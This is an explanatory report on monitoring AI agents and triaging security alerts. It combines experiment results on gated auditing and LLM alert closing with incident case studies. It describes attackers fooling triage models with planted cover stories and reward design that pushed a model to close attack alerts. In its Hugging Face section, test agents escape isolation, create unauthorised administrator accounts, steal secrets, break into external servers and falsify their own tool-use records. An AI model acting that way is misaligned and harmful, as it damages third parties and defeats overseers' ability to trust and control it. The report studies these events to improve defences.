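C is the average number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) used to audit a run, and C₀ is that number before tuning. With λ set to 0.1, halving the original token use would raise J as much as a five-percentage-point increase in the detection rate. Over the five rounds, J rose from 0.325 to 0.829.

This formula gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a percentage point of detection. But if one run in 1,000 is harmful, then in every 100,000 runs, one more point of detection catches one more harmful run, while one more point of false positives adds about 1,000 false alarms. A company could change the weights to reflect how serious each kind of mistake is for it.

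The test used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a set of workplace tasks in which agents can do harm through malicious requests or carelessness. Zhang and colleagues used only runs where two automatic graders agreed on whether the agent had done harm, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Of the 149 test runs, 81 were harmful.

| Method | Audits per run | Tokens per run | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
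|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Audit every action | 8.15 | 47,800 | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Gate before tuning | 6.64 | 34,000 | 37.0% | 13.2% |
| Gate after tuning | 2.33 | 14,600 | 72.8% | 5.9% |

The tuned gate reduced the number of audits by 71% and halved the false-positive rate. Fewer audits probably gave the auditor fewer chances to flag a harmless run by mistake. The untuned version audited most actions but did far worse, which suggests that the auditor's instructions mattered as well as the choice of which actions to audit.

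The low false-positive rate may not hold elsewhere. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs (24.2%), compared with 4 of 68 (5.9%) on the test set. The higher rate is surprising because most of the validation tasks had also appeared in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that some harmless validation runs were repeatedly judged suspicious. These samples are too small for a company to tell which rate to expect from its own agents.

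The detection rate also depends on how refusals are counted. In 14 of the 59 harmful runs that the tuned system detected, the only warning was the auditing model's provider refusing to process the trace, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a detection. If they had ignored refusals, the detection rate would have been at least 55.6%, compared with at least 64.2% for auditing every action. One refusal occurred because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and removing that word ended the refusal. Treating refusals as warnings is sensible, but a provider could remove those detections at any time by changing its safety filter.

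### What the gate missed

Auditing every action caught ten harmful runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the action that gave the agent away:

- In two runs, the agent upgraded a software dependency or made a call through a Python interface, using words that were not on the gate's list.
- In another, the harm was in the agent's final report, which no rule covered.
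- In the remaining two, the agent clicked something in a browser. The log stored the number of the page element but not its text, so the gate couldn't tell what the agent had clicked.

Adding keywords would catch the dependency upgrade and the Python call, but might miss the same actions done another way. Catching the clicks would require better records. In the other five runs, the auditor examined the relevant actions but underrated their severity.

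If one run in 1,000 were harmful, about 1.2% of the runs flagged by the tuned system would be harmful, by the precision formula given earlier. That share would be about 0.7% if every action were audited, and about 0.3% for the tuned system at its validation rates. The invented company's 10,000 runs a day would include ten harmful ones. The tuned system would stop about seven of these, along with about 590 harmless runs, or 2,400 at the validation rate. At half an hour per run, checking even 590 runs would take nearly 300 hours a day.

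The gate reduces the resources needed for auditing, but its flags are not reliable enough to send straight to a SOC. They would be more useful for ranking runs or for blocking single actions, as Claude Code's filter does.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on two simulated teams of agents, one under attack from outside and the other with a compromised member. It caught all 20 attacks, flagged none of the 20 harmless runs and used over 80% fewer tokens than auditing every action. But the harmless runs contained little that would trigger the gate, and in one of the two scenarios it never fired on them. A system with a 10% false-positive rate would still have a 12% chance of raising no false alarms in 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which would be a much harder test.

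### AI models that close alerts

Closing an alert is riskier than ranking it low, because analysts may never look at it again. Canale tested automatic closing in the simulated company, which produces about 415,000 log events a day. Software combined related detections into alerts, and a Google model then classified each alert using up to 25 of the events behind it. The system closed any alert classified as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

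| Method | False positives per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No model | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with stricter limits | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

The models removed about 90% of false positives but also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. Because one attack can set off several alerts, Canale also counted the attacks left with no open alert. These made up 31% to 44% of the attacks the system had detected. Precision rose from 57% to 88%, so a SOC that tracked only precision would have thought the models were working well.

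Over the day and a half that Canale scored, flash-lite removed about 45 false positives and lost 17 attacks. Few SOCs would accept removing fewer than three false positives per lost attack, but the simulation contained 73 attacks in that time, far more than a real company would face. If attacks were 1,000 times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, the model would remove about 2,600 false positives for each attack it lost.

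Canale's stricter limits allowed the model to close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks. A redesigned system did better by giving the model fewer decisions. It sent rare, severe detections and all alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 judged the rest under the same limits. The new system also used better rules and combined evidence from connected accounts and machines.

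In three simulations, the redesigned system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model lost none of the other 25. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, the model lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The detection stage missed far more attacks, 82 of the original 209. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used for tuning.

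### Cover stories and training rewards

Attackers can also write text that the model will read. In Canale's tests, planted commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible excuses did. Another AI model played an attacker who saw only the verdict and could try again. Within eight attempts, it got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks that flash-lite had kept open. One successful text described a debugging program as authorised for an urgent fix. Gemini 4 was harder to fool. It closed 17% after the first attempt and no more after the next three.

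An AI agent's account of its own actions could mislead a model in the same way, even if no one intended it to. This is a reason to withhold such accounts from the model, as Claude Code's filter does.

Training can also push a model towards closing too much. Canale fine-tuned a small open model on labelled alerts, then trained it further with rewards. It received 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false positive earned nothing. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the expected rewards are:

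- closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending to an analyst: 0.5p

A model that maximized its expected reward would therefore close any alert with p below 0.4, even one it gave a 39% chance of being an attack. On attack types missing from its training data, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before this stage and between 43% and 86% after it, across six training runs. Canale considers the rewards a plausible explanation for the increase but could not test this directly.

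### Investigating before closing

How a model investigates alerts can matter as much as which model it is. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network and let it search the surrounding logs. An attack produced 225 of the alerts. They compared five common procedures, such as searching step by step or taking a vote among several investigations. The best procedure missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

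A common mistake was treating an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened. In the step-by-step procedure, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Asking the model to review its own decision also made results worse. In one procedure, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

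Tsegai and colleagues designed a procedure, AIDA, to prevent these mistakes. An AI investigator gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. An AI challenger, which can't see the investigator's reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. An AI judge then decides or requests more searches. The judge can close an alert only with evidence that the alert is harmless or after a thorough enough search. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

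This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated only those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts with no false positives, which is better than AIDA. Nobody could have known to write that filter in advance, but Tsegai and colleagues did adjust AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulation. They do not describe doing this for the five common procedures. Two of the datasets that Uetz and colleagues used also come from this simulation, and on one of them severity alone had an AUROC of 0.99.

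AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms, on a different simulation from the same collection. The challenger and judge probably contributed little to the low miss rate. In the main test they changed 31 verdicts, all on harmless alerts that the investigator had called attacks. On a sample of 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught the same share of attack alerts as the full procedure and used less than a fifth of the tokens, but it raised five false alarms instead of one.

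Amazon Web Services tested its own investigation agent on simulated attacks and false alarms in cloud systems. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and 73.4% of the false alarms across 794 cases. The paper's results by type of attack imply a slightly lower figure for false alarms, about 69%. The agent did worst on false alarms about malicious files, recognising only 47.8%. The cloud log it searched does not record which programs run on a machine. Coding agents do much of their work by running programs, so investigating alerts about them would also require endpoint records.

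Evidence from real SOCs is rarer. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) used investigation records from working SOCs to compare a single AI agent with a team of specialised agents. The team had a lower false-positive rate (14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent) but took longer, with a median of 152 seconds per alert compared with 45. Wei and colleagues do not report what share of attacks the team missed.

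The next table applies some of these results to the invented company, whose broad rule flags about 5,000 harmless actions and 4.5 harmful ones a day. The analyst reads a random sample of up to 96 of the alerts that the AI system leaves open.

| AI system | Attack alerts left open | Harmless alerts left open | Alerts remaining per day | Harmful actions found per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 5,005 | 0.09 |
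| Gemini 4 without stricter limits (Canale) | 64% | 10% | 510 | 0.55 |
| Amazon's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 97% | 27% | 1,340 | 0.31 |
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 97% | 1.2% | 63 | 4.4 |

The tests used different alerts, so the table can't show which system is best, and none is likely to do as well in a real SOC. The table does show why the share of attacks kept is a poor guide by itself. Gemini 4 closed a third of the attack alerts, but the analyst would still find more attacks with it than with the Amazon agent because the remaining queue would be shorter. A SOC with enough analysts to read 1,340 alerts a day would do better with the Amazon agent.

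### Checking the alerts and actions that nobody reads

Every selective method has blind spots, and a SOC won't find them by studying only the alerts it reads. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much a filter shortens the queue while missing no more than a set share of attacks, such as 2%. AIDA and the Amazon agent missed 3.1% and 2.9%, so both would narrowly fail at that limit. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend testing on alerts newer than the training data, since a filter that has already seen later events will do better in the test than it would in use.

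An alert filter's mistakes can become permanent when a SOC trains it on closed alerts as examples of harmless activity. If the filter wrongly closes an alert about an agent reading customer records, the next version may learn to close similar alerts with more confidence. Ndichu and colleagues call for safeguards against this "suppression drift" and against blind spots that attackers could create deliberately.

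A SOC therefore needs to sample the alerts that its filter closes, but a purely random sample is slow to find missed harm when harm is rare. At Canale's error rates, Gemini 4 would close about 4,500 of the invented company's alerts a day, and 1.6 of them would concern harmful actions. An analyst who reread 20 closed alerts each day would find a harmful one about every 140 working days.

Sampling closed alerts by the reason they were closed should find missed attacks faster. Across the five common procedures that Tsegai and colleagues tested, about 18% of the alerts closed after a search found nothing came from the attack, compared with about 9% of the other closed alerts. If the same pattern held in its own records, a SOC that concentrated on alerts closed after such searches would find missed attacks about twice as quickly.

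A company with a rule gate could have the AI auditor examine every action in a random 2% of runs. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, this would increase the number of audits by about 5%. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, the extra audits would catch about one harmful run every 40 days that the gate had missed.

Planted attacks measure a filter's miss rate sooner than random samples do. If a SOC sent 50 varied simulated attacks through its filter and the filter kept all of them, the true miss rate for attacks of those kinds would probably be below 6%. But this tests only the kinds of attack that someone has thought of. In Canale's simulations, tuned detection rules found 85% of attacks of types that existed at tuning and 22% of attacks from ten types written later. Random samples can also turn up kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

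## Case reports: what was recorded and who acted on it

Choosing the right alerts only helps if someone acts on them. At Target in 2013 and OpenAI in 2026, staff saw software alerts early in a serious break-in but did not stop the break-in. When an attacker stole access tokens from the Drift chat agent in 2025, at least one victim learned of the theft from other companies. In a different kind of failure, most agencies did not record what a 2021 US government order required.

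### Target, 2013

In November 2013, attackers used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the network of Target, a large US retailer. They installed malware on Target's tills and took about 40 million card numbers, along with other details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), written before Target had finished its own investigation, reconstructs the attack from press reports, testimony and security companies' analyses.

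Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one server around 28 November. On 30 November a newer detection system, made by FireEye, raised urgent alerts about the same server, where the attackers were installing software to send the stolen data out. The system raised more alerts when they updated that software around midnight on 2 December. Target's executives testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December. Target removed most of the malware three days later.

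According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's SOC in Bangalore saw the first alerts and escalated the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. This is well documented, but the evidence that alert fatigue was the cause is thin. Alahmadi and colleagues write only that the alarm "might have faced skepticism". The Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought Target might have mistaken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Neither account gives the number of alerts Minneapolis received or the share that were false.

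Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. That decision could have resulted from fatigue, distrust of the alerts or too little information. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", the FireEye system was only months old, and the office that made the decision was not the one that first examined the alert. Target had also turned off the feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say most SOCs avoid such automation because false positives have made them distrust their tools, which is indirect evidence of the same problem at Target.

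Fewer alerts would have helped if the Minneapolis team had more escalated cases than it could handle, but neither account establishes that it did. Grouping alerts by machine looks more promising. Two products had flagged the same server within days of each other, and an analyst who saw those warnings together would have had more reason to investigate than one who saw a single "malware.binary" alert.

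It is less clear that an access review would have helped. The contractor had remote access for billing and project management, and those permissions might have looked reasonable. Public reports do not explain how the attackers got from that access to the tills.

### The US logging order of 2021

In August 2021 OMB, the US budget office, issued memorandum M-21-31, which set logging requirements for federal agencies. It cited the SolarWinds attack, in which spies entered agencies' networks through a compromised software update, as a reason for keeping better records. Agencies had to collect logs from sources such as sign-in systems, endpoint software, network devices and cloud services, and keep most of them searchable for 12 months and then in cheaper storage for another 18. The memorandum set four tiers of progress, from "not effective" to "advanced", and gave agencies two years to reach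 the highest.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that only 3 of 23 agencies had reached the advanced tier. Three more were at the basic tier, and 17 were still at the lowest, "not effective". The lowest tier included agencies that had met some but not all of the most critical requirements, so those 17 may still have had useful logs. Agencies said the obstacles included staff shortages and technical difficulties.

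This case shows that recording on this scale can be a burden before anyone reads the logs, although it has no single alert to follow. The tiers mainly graded how agencies collected and managed logs and did not measure how many attacks they found, so the audit can't show whether the three advanced agencies were any safer.

M-26-14, the memorandum that replaced this order in 2026, halved the searchable period. For the invented company, the same change would reduce the full text in searchable storage from about 3.7 terabytes to 1.8. However, an agency that follows only the new 12-month minimum may have no records from the start of an attack that goes unnoticed for more than a year.

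### The theft of Drift's tokens, 2025

Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, an online service where they keep sales and support records. Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

Google's threat intelligence group reported in August 2025 that an attacker had stolen such tokens and used them to export data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Some tokens also gave access to other services, and the attacker used them to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

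Salesforce recorded the exports. The attacker deleted the export jobs, but according to Google the underlying logs survived, so customers could still search them. Drift's agent traces would probably have shown nothing, because the attacker used the tokens directly, without the chat agent. A company that monitored only its agents' prompts and tool calls would have missed the theft.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said the two companies told it about the problem on 23 August, six days after the attacker last accessed its Salesforce account. Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own access tokens. As at Target, the company had the records but learned of the theft from outsiders.

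A review of granted access could have revealed part of the exposure beforehand. A website chat agent may need to create a sales lead or look up a customer, but it is hard to see why it would need to export every support case. If the agent had never used its access to support cases, comparing the permissions granted with those used would have identified the excess. But if it read support cases every day, the access would have looked necessary, and the company would have needed a separate limit on bulk exports.

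The review would probably not have found the passwords and keys, which customers had typed into support messages. Salesloft's customers also could not see how well it protected the tokens. Restricting where a token works can help even after someone steals it. Okta said the attacker tried to use a token against its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

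A narrow rule that alerted on Drift's first bulk export, or on the use of its token from an unfamiliar address, would have produced few false alarms. To use it, a company would have needed to send its Salesforce logs to its SOC and have someone ready to cancel the token.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

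METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem, three of them from alerts.

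| Date | What staff or software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to the test and a message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agents had overloaded an internal software store | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the store; testing resumed on 7 July |
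| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI does not explain why its staff let the test continue. Scanning a network is ordinary behaviour in a hacking test, so staff may have treated the alert as a benign trigger once they knew its source. They had identified the source correctly, but that did not establish whether the agents had permission for the activity.

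Information also got lost between the first two alerts. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July its existence, and the significance of agents communicating, "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. Those leaders dealt with the damaged software store while the behaviour that caused the damage continued. Recording more would not have solved this, because the company already knew about the message board.

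OpenAI does not blame the volume of alerts or report how many its staff received, so this case is weak evidence for alert fatigue. Low weekend staffing is another possible explanation. All three alerts fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, but OpenAI does not say how many people were on duty.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. By 14:43, agents had stolen further credentials and were using them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security tool itself. Stopping the test within two hours of the alert might have prevented this theft, which OpenAI describes as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

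### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits selective monitoring with finding the attack. A language model separated security signals from daily noise, and the links between several signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the weekend response had been too slow, even though the filter had worked.

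Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process the attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. A SOC that relies on AI to investigate alerts should check in advance that its model will process real attack data.

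Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere.

### What it took to read the records

METR worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries that OpenAI had kept. The transcripts included the models' reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The half hour per run assumed earlier for the invented company would be far too short for agents like these.

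METR's team used AI to do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in model usage over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. A company might pay that after a serious incident but not for routine review. One AI reviewer missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had sometimes been misleading.

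The records also had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. METR believes it had a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity for the period. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made the record show a command or result that differed from the real one. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

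OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI and METR are describing different logs or runs. Either way, investigators should compare an agent's trace with records the agent cannot change.

The times and decisions in the table come from OpenAI's account of the alerts, which METR's work does not confirm. The response and the effectiveness of the safeguards were outside METR's agreed scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

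### Whether narrower monitoring would have caught the agents

A few narrow alert rules could have given OpenAI clearer warnings. An alert on any new administrator account would have flagged a violation that is hard to mistake for part of the test. Agents created unauthorised administrator accounts on 26 June, nine days before responders discovered the break-in to the software store. Successful internet access from an environment meant to have none would have been another strong signal. Agents regained such access on 8 July, three days before they first ran commands at Hugging Face.

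OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack and gives no false-positive rate. It also says that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the models' output in the test as unsafe, but a filter that looks for hacking could also flag honest attempts at a hacking test.

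The new response rule may matter more than the new monitors. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The scanning on 27 June was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the test.

The rule will be hard to maintain if false alerts are common. METR reports that the test involved tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly sent a severe alert for 1 in 1,000 of them would raise 20 false alerts, and each could halt the work. Staff might then start dismissing alerts quickly to avoid another interruption.

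### Hindsight and the cases nobody writes up

A case report starts from a known disaster and works backwards, so the important alert stands out more than it did at the time. An account in Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) says the FireEye alarms should have been "impossible to miss". That judgement would be fair if Target's security team in Minneapolis received three urgent alerts that week, but much less so if it received 3,000. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise calls the earlier signals warnings in its title. OpenAI accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

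The same account of the Target case says the alarms came before any card data left the network, which is true of the alerts on 30 November but probably not of those around midnight on 2 December. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff cite one analysis that puts the first transfers on 2 December and another that found the attackers sent data only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. If both are right, the theft had already begun when the later alerts fired. A timeline that groups all the alerts together therefore makes it look as if Target had longer to act before the theft began than it did.

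Selection is a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 SOCs each ignore one alert like Target's, and only one of those alerts is real. Investigators write about the company that suffers the breach, but nobody writes about the other 999, which made the same decision without harm. A reader who sees only the published case would conclude that ignoring such an alert leads to disaster, when it did so once in 1,000 times. The decision may still have been wrong, because a breach can cost far more than 999 unnecessary investigations, but we can't tell from the case report.

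Published cases also leave out attacks that a SOC stopped early and attacks that nobody discovered. Publicity affects which incidents become known. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The rapid rise in known cases is therefore weak evidence of how fast such incidents were becoming more common.

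OpenAI could test how much hindsight affects its own case by removing identifying details from the 27 June alert, mixing it with alerts from tests that ended harmlessly, and giving them all to analysts who do not know the outcomes. If the analysts escalated the 27 June alert no more often than the others, it probably contained too little information for anyone to act on. If they usually picked it out, OpenAI should look more closely at the conditions in which its on-call staff made the decision.
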